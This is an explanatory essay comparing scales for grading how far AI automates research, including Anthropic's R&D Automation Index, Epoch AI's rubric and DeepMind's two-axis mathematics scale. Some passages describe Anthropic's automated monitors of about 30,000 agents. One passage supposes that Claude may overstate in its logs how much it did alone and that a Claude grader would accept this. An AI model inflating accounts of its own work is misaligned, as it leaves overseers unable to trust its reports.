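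To make a finer list, Epoch AI reviewed earlier studies, brainstormed, and collected as many tasks as it could. It sorted the tasks, over sixty in all, into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. The fourth category, Run, might start with a test for AI models and its supporting software, and end with a set of results. Its three subcategories are monitoring training and test runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the service to users reliable. Tasks under monitoring include watching runs as they happen and catching problems early.

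Epoch AI split a task if it thought AI would plausibly take over some parts much earlier than others. It made finer divisions where the work depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. It considered arranging the list by phases of a model's development, but jobs such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared in several places.

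This rule suits a profile well. If half of a task is easy to automate and the other half is hard, a single grade for the whole task has the same defect as a single grade for a laboratory. But applying the rule requires forecasting when AI will take over each part. Someone who expects AI to acquire research taste at the same time as coding skill would divide the work into fewer parts.

### What the grades from 0 to 5 mean

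Epoch AI gave each task a grade for how much current AI automates it.

| Grade | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps to look something up, brainstorm or polish a text | The task, in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task by a meaningful amount | Most of the steering, and a review of everything |
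| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The grades are numbered like the driving levels but have different meanings. At grade 4, a person still supervises and corrects the AI. This is closest to driving Level 2, where the driver watches the road while the system steers, though a researcher can often wait and check the finished work. At driving Level 4, the person in the car may sleep, and only grade 5 resembles that. News reports have already explained these grades by comparing them with cars. A reader who knows what Level 4 means on a freeway could conclude that AI needs far less supervision than it does.

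The rubric also doesn't specify fallback or an operational design domain, which make the driving levels precise. Grade 4 doesn't distinguish between an AI that notices its own mistake and stops and one that carries on until a person finds the mistake in the output. Monitoring a training run gets a single grade, although it may be much easier on familiar equipment than on a new type of chip. A profile could add a note on conditions to each grade, as SAE International does by pairing a level with a design domain.

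### From a list of tasks to a record of work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted Epoch AI's rubric in September 2026 to grade its own research, producing its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three kinds of measurement that would give the public a view inside AI companies. The other two cover how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

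IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development. It arranged these in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

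Epoch AI graded what it thought current AI does for AI research in general, while Anthropic graded the work of one company. Anthropic's approach also addresses people's tendency to forget the dull parts of their jobs when brainstorming. Its sample of 15,000 tasks in 378 fine categories, about 40 in each on average, is unlikely to miss anything routine.

The sample could still miss work that leaves no record. An agent's coding session produces a complete log, but if two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a project, the only trace may be that the project stops. Decisions about what to study and whether a result is believable probably happen in conversation more often than coding does. If so, the sample contains too few of these decisions, and Claude's share of the work looks larger than it is.

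The results also depend on how finely a rater divides the work into tasks. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how two Chinese research institutes built a small language model with the help of AI agents. To prepare each source of training text, the team repeated a process in which rules filter the text, a strong model audits it, software collects the failures, people check samples, the filtering scripts change, and a final test uses held-back text. One rater might treat all this as a single task and give it a 3. Another might count six tasks, giving the human checks a 1 and the other five a 4. The share of tasks that AI leads would then be five-sixths instead of zero, even though the work is the same.

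Epoch AI's splitting rule makes this more likely, because it creates extra entries where a task is uneven. These entries can raise or lower the count of high grades, since splitting up the work around a training run may produce many high grades, while splitting up decisions that need taste may produce many low ones. Epoch AI accepts that others could reasonably choose a different level of detail. The individual grades are still informative, since a reader can see what each one refers to. Totals are less reliable, and it would be a mistake to compare a share of Anthropic's 378 categories with a share of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks.

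Any list that starts from the way people work has a deeper problem, because the tasks themselves can change. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems may have other ways to pass on what they have learned, so the task could disappear without AI ever getting good at it. New tasks will also arise, such as checking the output of many agents at once. Epoch AI warns that if future AI makes progress by a route that looks nothing like current research, a list of human tasks "would completely miss the action".

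This seems tolerable for now, because people and AI at these companies still share most of the work and have to divide it in ways that people understand. Anthropic could also draw a new sample every few months, but it would then face a familiar problem from inflation statistics. Statisticians who keep the same basket of goods end up pricing things that nobody buys, but changing the basket means they are no longer comparing like with like. People who maintain an index of research automation will often have to make the same choice at the current pace of change.

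### Who gives the grades

Epoch AI's staff graded the tasks themselves, and call the result "quite subjective". In *How close is AI to taking my job*, they defend this kind of judgment by arguing that benchmarks lead researchers to study what is easy to measure. Giving up some rigour, they argue, lets researchers look at tasks that people do at work and check them again regularly as AI improves.

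That trade is reasonable for most of the scale, because it is hard to confuse a task that AI never touches with one that it completes alone. Grades 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart. At 3 a person "makes calls" and directs the AI closely, and at 4 a person corrects its course. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model has got worse at arithmetic, reads its interim report and tells it to look at the training data first. One rater could call that close direction and another could call it a correction. Much of the public discussion of Anthropic's index depends on the share of work at grade 4, so it matters how often two raters would agree. Having several people grade the same tasks independently would be an easy way to find out.

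Anthropic replaced human judgment with Claude's, which is practical because a model can apply the same instructions to thousands of tasks and do so again the following month. But the rater and the worker are both Claude models, and using a separate one to grade helps only a little. If Claude tends to overstate in its logs how much it did without help, a second Claude model may well share that tendency and accept the logs as accurate.

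It is less clear which way the company's interests would bias the grades. A high figure advertises the product and supports the case for slowing down, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made days before. A low figure would reassure anyone who worries that the company is losing control of its research. None of this shows that the grades are wrong, but an outsider has no simple way to correct for any bias.

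Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and to have them monitor figures like these. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, has already made one related assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access to internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster.

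According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research. This agrees with the direction of the index but can't confirm the grades, because speed and division of work are different quantities. A company might double its pace by automating a few slow steps, or hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed because people remain busy with the rest. Anthropic's researchers could check the grades more directly by grading a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

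### Uneven results

According to the index, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was not autonomous in any of it. By subtraction, nearly two-thirds of the work was at exactly "collaborates", where people still made the decisions and put the parts together.

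Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the step from "collaborates" to "leads" worries people because they fear AI will begin to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction AI research should take. Under the rubric, however, Claude can lead a task without making such decisions. If a person asks Claude to get a crashed training run going again, and Claude does most of the work, then Claude leads that task even though it had no say in what the run was for. Claude would be setting the direction of research only if it also led the tasks in which people now choose that direction.

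The 26% could consist entirely of repairs, entirely of decisions about what to study, or of a mix of the two. These possibilities would have very different implications for human control, but they produce the same total. Grades for individual tasks would distinguish them, which is the strongest reason to publish a profile of grades as well as the headline figure.

The rubric also gives a 4 to very different levels of supervision, from reading every line to glancing at the result. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic simultaneously in August. People can't watch that many agents step by step. According to IT之家, one automated system checks actions before agents take them, and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions that month. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000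 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, and researchers presumably check the quality of the work separately.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) raises a different objection, that the index records how people and AI divide and supervise the work but doesn't compare their abilities. It therefore can't settle whether AI will surpass human researchers at AI research within nine months, a forecast the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributed to an unnamed contact at Anthropic. AI companies also have no common way of measuring automation, so a rival's 40% might not mean more automation than Anthropic's 26%.

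The driving levels have the same limit, but the grades give some indirect evidence of ability. A company that keeps handing over most of a task for months has probably found the results good enough to use. This evidence is weaker than a test, since the company may accept somewhat worse work if it is much cheaper or faster.

In ZGCM-1, a much smaller project, people did the rating. Nine core contributors assessed how independently AI agents had worked on different parts of building the model. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment than to designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgment and direction. Owen's interviewees had expected something similar two years earlier, when they saw engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

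Two decisions the team describes suggest why the stages differed. During one training job, computing speed slowly fell from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second on each chip. Freeing some memory helped a little, and clearing memory at regular intervals brought the speed back to 585. In a case like this, an agent can tell from one number whether there is a problem and whether its fix worked.

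The team could not choose an architecture by comparing a single number. It tested six designs for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. The fastest processed 9,566 tokens, or fragments of text, per second on each chip, with a prediction error of 1.93. The team chose it over a slightly slower design with an error of 1.92. The chosen design ran 1.13 times as fast as the standard one on short texts and 3.94 times as fast on very long ones, so the choice made sense for a team that wanted its model to handle long documents. Agents could run all these comparisons and still be unable to choose a design until someone had decided what the model was for.

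Nine people's opinions of their own project are weak evidence, and the team had a stake in the outcome, since the report promotes its way of working with agents. That stake gave the raters a motive to inflate every grade, but it doesn't explain why they rated architecture and algorithm design lower than the rest, so the order of the ratings is more trustworthy than their absolute level. The same may be true of Anthropic's index. If Claude overrates itself on every task, the individual grades will be too high, but a comparison between tasks could still be accurate.

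The order of the tasks also matters for forecasts, which were Epoch AI's reason for making a list. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's figures and forecasts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Leading most of the work would continue the rise already seen in the index. Full automation would be a larger change, because no task had reached grade 5 by August. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, so the forecast isn't fanciful. But it assumes that the tasks still at low grades will follow the others upwards. If those are mostly choices like the one between two attention designs, their grades matter most for the forecast, because a rise in the overall share could come entirely from other tasks.

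## The case for several axes, or for description without levels

A stage profile has many grades, but they all measure how much of the work a machine does. A system could get the top grade at every stage of a project and still produce a result nobody needed. Some researchers would keep the grades and add a second scale for the result's importance or some other quality. Others would drop the grades and describe who did what.

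### Two axes for mathematics

Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a scale with two axes in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). They built Aletheia, an AI agent that drafts a proof, then checks and revises it until the proof passes or the agent runs out of attempts. They cite the driving levels as a precedent for grading autonomy, but argue that mathematics needs at least one more axis, for the significance of the result.

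Their reason is that very few people, perhaps only a handful for a given research problem, can judge how much a new theorem matters. Even when a proof is certainly correct, an outsider may be unable to tell a major advance from a trivial result. AI companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate, and according to Feng and colleagues, mathematicians now do too, because papers that credit AI attract more publicity.

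A claim that AI has solved a problem open for decades can be true but misleading. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website now tracks. One of them, posed in 1980 and still marked open, turned out to be nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam used to select China's team for a high-school mathematics contest.

The autonomy axis has three grades. At H, people produce the core mathematics, and AI gives minor help such as a literature search or a routine proof. At C, people and AI both contribute something essential. At A, AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention. The significance axis runs from 0 to 4. The table shows where Feng and colleagues placed their own results.

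| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: fit for a contest or a student exercise | | | Four Erdős problems |
| 1: new, but too minor for a research paper | | | One Erdős problem |
| 2: publishable in a reputable journal | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
| 3: major advance, fit for the top five journals | | | |
| 4: landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | | | |

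Unlike driving levels, these grades apply to individual results. Aletheia contributed to work in all three columns, and grading that work doesn't require deciding which level Aletheia itself has reached.

The second axis makes a large difference here. Five of the six autonomous results fall below the standard of a research paper, while all four results that involved more human work meet it. A ladder that measured only autonomy would put the five minor solutions above the four papers.

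Feng and colleagues deliberately made the significance grades coarse to avoid arguments about ranking human work. Grade 2 covers the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential. They warn that an A2 paper does not show that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. The wide grade makes sense for restraining publicity, but it tracks progress poorly, since a system could improve a great deal without leaving grade 2.

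The boundary between H and C is harder to apply than it looks. One of the H2 papers, on algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty, needed a bound from number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano proved one that was good enough, and several colleagues found variants of the argument. Aletheia then proved a better bound than any other attempt, human or AI, and the paper uses it. Feng and colleagues chose H because the AI's contribution is a small part of the paper and the human authors could have supplied it. The second reason is odd, since nobody who tried had found the better bound. Perhaps they meant that the paper would have worked without the better bound. Either way, the grade depends on a guess about what people would have done without AI.

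They make a similar choice about inspiration. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI makes no mathematical contribution, they rate the result H, even if the research would not have happened otherwise. Another committee could reasonably rate it C.

Grade A also covers more than one kind of independence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes several notions of autonomous discovery. In one, a system with access to all published mathematics has to go beyond what people know. In another, a hypothetical "MathZero" starts with only the foundations and has to rediscover human mathematics. On Google DeepMind's axes, everything MathZero rediscovered would presumably be A0, the same as a solved exercise, because none of it would be new. A third axis, for how much a system knew at the start, would distinguish these rediscoveries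 from solved exercises, but it is hard to see where to stop adding axes.

### What an interaction card records

Feng and colleagues also propose a *human-AI interaction card*, a short table that lists, in order, what people asked or did and what the AI returned. Each card links to the full prompts and outputs.

The cards for the two C2 papers describe quite different collaborations. In one, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo were studying independent sets, which are groups of points in a network with no two directly connected. They asked an AI model to prove an inequality, and it did. They then asked Aletheia for a harder extension, and it returned an outline with the crucial ideas. Lee and Seo worked out the details and devised some simpler proofs of their own.

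The other project started from Aletheia's solution to an Erdős problem about infinite sums. The mathematicians proved a more general version and asked an AI model for a further "meaningful, interesting generalization". The model suggested one, with informal reasons for believing it. The mathematicians then extended it by weakening one of its conditions, wrote a rigorous proof, and found examples showing that they could not improve the result.

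In Lee and Seo's project, the AI supplied the strategy and people completed the proof. In the Erdős project, people set the direction and did the final proof, and the AI supplied a solved case and a conjecture. Both projects get the grade C2, so the cards show more than the grade does about which parts of a mathematician's job AI is taking over.

The card for the A2 paper is the simplest. The paper concerns eigenweights, constants that arise in a branch of geometry related to number theory. A person asked Aletheia to compute them for one family of mathematical objects and then for two more, and it answered correctly each time. But the card omits how people arrived at the problem. The question came from earlier work by Feng and two other mathematicians, and the project grew out of an internal test in which AI made no progress by itself on most of the problems. People noticed that this one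 was promising and pursued it. The card could easily have included the number of problems tried.

Cards also suit some ways of working better than others. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), a mathematician and several AI agents share an editable plan of a proof. The mathematician chooses the overall approach, then can click on any step to inspect it, change it or have an agent prove it. If a step is too hard, the mathematician can break it into smaller steps and repeat the process, to any depth. A card that listed every exchange behind such a proof might run to hundreds of lines. Feng and colleagues accept that their template will not fit every project.

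Levels don't fit this kind of work easily either. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) defines five levels for mathematics and machine learning, but one researcher may use several of them in the same project, and a fully autonomous system may delegate tasks to less autonomous parts. Its levels therefore describe how a task is done, and a project as a whole may not fit any one level.

### Axes for laboratories

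It makes sense to grade a laboratory's machines and software separately. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, mention devices that load one sample after another into an instrument. These save a great deal of labour but make no scientific decisions. Conversely, software can choose every experiment while people do all the bench work. Two grades would distinguish these cases, but a single scale might place them at adjacent levels.

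The software has more than one job. *Autonomous chemistry* (2024) divides a self-driving laboratory into its hardware, its coordinator software and its AI agent, and considers how the choice of each affects the research the laboratory can do. If a laboratory had an excellent agent for choosing experiments but a coordinator that stopped at every fault, people would still spend much of the day beside the machines. Some chemists also want to measure performance. Lab Manager's *Do AI-Driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* reports a proposal for definitions and performance metrics for these laboratories.

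Another pair of axes comes from research on robots and applies to any kind of machine. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue that "autonomy" has two everyday senses. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. A machine with plenty of freedom and little ability is more dangerous, and Bradshaw and colleagues call this combination over-trust.

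These axes also help with research ladders. When a shared facility keeps a capable system under close supervision, as Le Houx recommends, the facility limits the system's self-directedness without changing its self-sufficiency. A single level can't show whether people supervise a system because it needs help or because a mistake would have serious consequences.

Even a good balance between capability and independence may not be enough. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that people work badly with a capable and independent machine if they can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. A scientist who receives a finished result from such a system may not know which alternatives it rejected.

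### Levels named after the person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) keeps a numbered scale but measures only self-directedness. It treats autonomy as a decision by the developer, separate from what the agent can do, and names each level after the role that remains for the user. To show that ability need not change between levels, its example uses the same agent at every level, with the same tools and the same request for a research report on generative AI in the United States.

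| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks which topics to explore, and the user can comment but not take over |
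| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for passwords, missing access or approval of important steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Agents at different levels ask the user for different kinds of help, as well as different amounts. Before writing the report, a Level 3 agent may ask the user what the format should achieve, while a Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. This distinction would be useful in research, where approving one hypothesis contributes much less than suggesting what to look for.

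The names are also easier to understand than those in most research ladders, because a reader doesn't need to know any chemistry to see what an approver does. But they don't show how important the person's decisions are. Someone who approves the format of a report and someone who approves a dangerous experiment are both approvers. Approvers may also stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever they are shown, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open problem.

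It also proposes measuring an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. A tester first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester reruns the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then adds more help each round until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

This test is sensible, but it seems to measure self-sufficiency. An agent that can do every task alone would get Level 5, even if its developer designed it to consult the user before acting. The result also depends on the tasks, since almost any agent could reach Level 5 if they were easy enough.

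### Advice to abandon levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers, recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The task force had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions. It had also reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did not help anyone design a system.

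One objection was that levels misrepresent what happens during a mission. An uncrewed aircraft might follow its route by itself while a person interprets its video and decides where to send it next. The aircraft is then operating at several levels at once, and the mix changes between take-off and landing.

The Defense Science Board task force thought that levels did more harm when used as a development plan. Sheridan had meant his scale to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Later developers turned it into a series of milestones and added whatever functions the next level required, when they should have asked what the person and the machine needed to achieve together. The task force said this produced brittle systems that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

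The task force proposed that designers look at each system in three ways. They would ask which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and how much a machine could help each of them. They would also ask how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission, and examine five trade-offs in which more autonomy can have hidden drawbacks. For example, software that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

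This framework transfers to research fairly well. A student, the head of a laboratory and a funder make different decisions, and a university might want to automate the student's choice of the next sample but not the funder's choice of field. The trade-off over plans also arises in research, because a laboratory that runs 200 planned experiments as quickly as possible may do 190 of them after an early result has made the series pointless.

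The advice to use the three-part framework had some influence. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the Pentagon's autonomy research, repeated it.

Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed the recommendation and added further objections. Their support is not fully independent, because the Defense Science Board's report cites work by David Woods, one of the article's four authors. Their most serious objection for research is that levels do not always have a clear order. If one system forms its own hypotheses but relies on people for every experiment, and another runs every experiment but only on hypotheses that people supply, it is not obvious which is more autonomous.

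They also object that levels treat work as something to divide between a person and a machine, and so overlook teamwork. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, instead propose designing joint work around interdependence. In *MathCoPilot*, for example, an agent's proof of one step may lead the mathematician to change the overall plan, which gives the agent different steps to prove. The share of steps the agent proved would not show how each side's work depended on the other's.

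Most of these arguments are about design. The task force concluded that levels do not help engineers build better systems, and this seems well founded. Feng and colleagues wanted to stop the public from misunderstanding existing results, and a coarse grade may still be useful for that.

### Seven questions in place of a grade

Coley, Eyke and Jensen propose a description designed for research, made up of seven questions about any piece of computer-assisted discovery. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) applies these questions to 14 examples, including Adam, the robot scientist from King's group, and a search by Weber and colleagues for molecules that block thrombin, an enzyme involved in blood clotting.

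| Question | Adam | The thrombin search |
|---|---|---|
| How broad is the goal? | Find which yeast genes encode which enzymes | Find molecules that block one enzyme |
| How constrained is the search? | To deletions of 15 genes | To 160,000 possible molecules |
| How does the project select experiments? | Software uses its model | A genetic algorithm alters and recombines earlier candidates |
| How much better is this than trying everything? | Trying everything would have been affordable | It needed perhaps 100 to 1,000 times fewer experiments |
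| Who performs the experiments? | Robots, with a few manual steps | People |
| Who interprets the results? | Software, in a nearly closed loop | People |
| Does the outcome add to general knowledge? | Yes, directly | Only after people interpret it |

Adam would rank well above the thrombin search on most ladders because it came close to running a closed loop. Such a ranking would leave out how much clever selection helped in each case. Adam chose among so few possibilities that it hardly mattered, whereas the algorithm in the thrombin search saved people an enormous amount of work.

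The question about constraints identifies the conditions a research system is designed for, as the operational design domain does for a driving system. Coley and colleagues compare a toy car that sets its own speed on a fixed track with a self-driving car in a city. Both succeed in the surroundings their makers intended, so a description that omitted those surroundings would make them look alike.

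In 2020, the 14 examples did worst on the first and last questions. In most of them, an expert had given the software a single number to improve, and people had to draw any wider conclusions. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, still describes the best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers", because they can generate only hypotheses that their equipment can test. Even without that limit, Coley expects people to define the goals, ethics and starting assumptions of research.

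The seven questions are closer to a scale than they seem. Coley and colleagues say that a system with fewer constraints is more autonomous, and that a discovery is more compelling if people can state its goal at a higher level. Each of these questions is therefore an axis without numbered grades. Readers can see the facts behind each judgment, but two people who apply the questions to the same laboratory may produce answers that are hard to compare.

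### Which criticisms of the driving levels apply to research

Some people who study driving criticize the levels, in part because of a gap at Level 3. If a Level 3 car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and she does not react, J3016 does not require the system to bring the car to a safe stop. The system could switch off after a warning period and leave nobody driving.

A system that keeps control until the driver responds, and stops the car safely if she doesn't, is clearly better than one that can leave the car with no one driving. The two designs have the same result when she takes over in time. Some critics conclude that J3016 lacks a level between 3 and 4 for a car designed for her to take over but able to manage if she doesn't. Others reply that a system that can always reach a safe stop is already Level 4, whatever its maker hopes she will do. On either view, Level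 3 seems a strange goal.

This objection applies only partly to research. Software that asks a scientist to check a result can usually wait until the next morning with no harm beyond the delay. Some experiments can't wait, such as those that use living cells or have only a few days on a neutron beam. For these, a useful description would include what the system does if nobody answers, which hardly any research ladder specifies.

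Critics also say that numbered levels imply a direction. Most people who see a list from 0 to 5 assume that 5 is the goal, although SAE International says its levels are not a ranking. The levels encourage companies to pursue cars that need no help from their surroundings, even though better roads, maps and communication between vehicles might achieve more. The same applies to research, probably more strongly. A laboratory that wants better discoveries may gain more from reliable data or easier-to-use instruments than from automating the last decision that people make.

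A related complaint is that the levels are defined for a fixed task. They measure how much of today's driving a machine has taken over, but not whether buses or some new kind of transport would serve a town better. Research is even less likely than driving to keep its present form, as Epoch AI's warning about its own task list suggests.

Critics also object to calling prototypes with a safety driver "Level 4", because the public learns little from the label about how much help the cars need. The same objection applies to any scale that grades research systems by their makers' intentions, but not to the mathematics grades, because Feng and colleagues grade finished work by what people and AI contributed to it.

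*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* describes surveys that compared how well ordinary people understood the six driving levels and a set of categories written for consumers. The new categories had mixed results. With both schemes, people were best at recognising the extremes, so the paper proposes telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". Better wording may therefore not be enough to make a research scale with five or six levels clear. The nearest equivalent to "driving" or "riding" in research would be whether a person still has to check the result before anyone relies on it.

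### What descriptions are bad at

Defenders of levels can accept much of this and still argue that descriptions are impractical. A funder with 300 proposals can sort them by level in a minute. Reading 300 interaction cards would take days, and the funder would still have to decide how to compare them. Descriptions are just as difficult to count. Because Anthropic had converted its tasks into grades, it could report that Claude's share of its research had risen. Written descriptions would contain more information, but nobody could tell from them whether the share had gone up.

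Rules also need thresholds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue after testing an agent. Each certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate. A hospital could then refuse any agent above Level 3 without studying its design. A similar rule would be hard to base on the Defense Science Board's five trade-offs, because people would have to weigh them anew in each case.

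But a threshold that is easy to enforce can still be in the wrong place. In an example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a Level 4 agent can do so only after a user approves a step. If the user approves with a single click, the risks are similar. Even the certificates rely partly on description, because each one applies only to one agent with a specific set of tools in a specific setting. If the developer adds a tool, the agent needs a new certificate.

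Supporters of description could make their records easier to count by giving every card the same few fields, each with only a few allowed answers. The fields might record who chose the question, who chose the method and who checked the result. The card would then be a small set of scales, and the two camps would mostly disagree about how much detail to keep.

The detail is still worth keeping, because a reader can work out a grade from a full record but not the reverse. Feng and colleagues published cards for three of their five research papers. The two without cards are the H2 papers, including the one with the disputed bound. They suggest that researchers publish the most important prompts and outputs for results graded C or A, where AI was essential. Under that rule, researchers who grade their own work H would not have to publish the evidence that could show the grade was wrong.

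## Whether levels work when the goal is open

The driving levels deliberately leave out the choice of destination, so a level copied from them usually can't record who chose the research question, although an interaction card can. The main argument against using driving levels for research starts from that omission.

### The argument from the destination

In one example from SAE International's J3016, the owner of a Level 5 car sends it to an airport to collect several family members and bring them home. The car would still be Level 5 if software had arranged the trip.

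Driving levels leave out the choice of destination. This matters little for driving, because the destination is easy to separate from the journey. Owners know where they want to go before the car sets off, and a closed road rarely changes that, even if it changes the route.

A research question is harder to separate from the research. Suppose chemists trying to raise the yield of a reaction notice that one catalyst also produces traces of an unfamiliar blue compound. They may ignore it, or drop the yield problem and spend two years on the compound. Whoever makes that decision is doing research, and can make it only because of what the experiments turned up.

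If research includes choosing and revising the question, a system can reach the top level of a scale that omits this work without ever having decided what is worth studying. Many people would not call such a system autonomous. King lists a related limitation of present systems, which is that they rarely "decide independently which scientific problems are important".

The claim that choosing the question is part of the work is the step most open to challenge. Plenty of scientists spend years on questions that someone else chose, and they are still doing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much AI development the company now delegates to AI, describes how its employees' tasks change with experience. New staff carry out a specified task, such as repairing an export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and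 work out the method themselves. Only the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

So choosing the question is part of an organisation's research, but not part of every researcher's job. A scale that leaves it out could describe a good junior colleague but would be inadequate for a whole laboratory. More researchers take part in revising the question, since even the most junior chemist has to decide whether the blue colour is worth mentioning.

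### Taking the question as given

Self-driving laboratories avoid the problem because people set the question beforehand. Eve, the drug-discovery robot that followed Adam, selected compounds to test, but King notes that people had set up the screening tests and chosen the targets. Within such limits, levels can work much as they do for driving.

The same levels are hard to apply to open problems because someone must first turn the open problem into a fixed one. In a demonstration published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. That question has no defined endpoint, so people chose a score for the agents to improve. It measured how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.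 Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing.

For a fixed question, that performance belongs near the top of any scale. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company releases. Someone then had to decide whether to improve the method, change the score or ask a different question, and a level assigned to the search alone doesn't cover that decision.

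Anthropic also argues that ideas that transform AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If people concentrate on setting direction and Claude does the rest, each person steers far more work than before, so research would speed up even if Claude never learned to judge what is worth studying. This argument is plausible, and it could be used to defend a scale that covers only execution. Such a scale may be good enough for forecasting the speed of research, but it is a poor guide to who controls the research.

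### Making the choice of question the top level

King's scale reserves the choice of question for Level 5, so no system can reach the top level by working on a problem that people supplied. This prevents the most obvious way of exaggerating a system's autonomy.

However, the boundary between Level 4 and the top level is hard to locate. A Level 4 system in King's scheme already formulates "subsidiary questions" within a broad domain that people define. In a project about catalysts, asking what the blue compound is would be a subsidiary question. If the project gradually shifts to studying the compound, that becomes the main problem, although there may be no day when anyone chose it.

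The ladder also assumes that choosing questions comes last. Yet a language model with no access to a laboratory can suggest research questions, and some of them may be good. King could fairly reply that suggesting questions is easy and the hard part is recognising the important ones. King says people are still better at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". But even a program that could judge which problems were important would rank below a robot that couldn't, if the program had no robot to run experiments.

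Another problem is that Level 5 depends on permission as well as ability. At Level 4, people set the high-level goals, resources and ethical limits, and decide when to review the work. An institution might keep those decisions for itself however capable its machines became. OpenAI's progress report *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. If people kept choosing its main problems, it would stay at King's Level 4 by design. This is consistent with King's definitions, which separate autonomy from capability, but many readers would take an empty Level 5 as a sign that machines can't do the work.

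### Grading the choice as a separate stage

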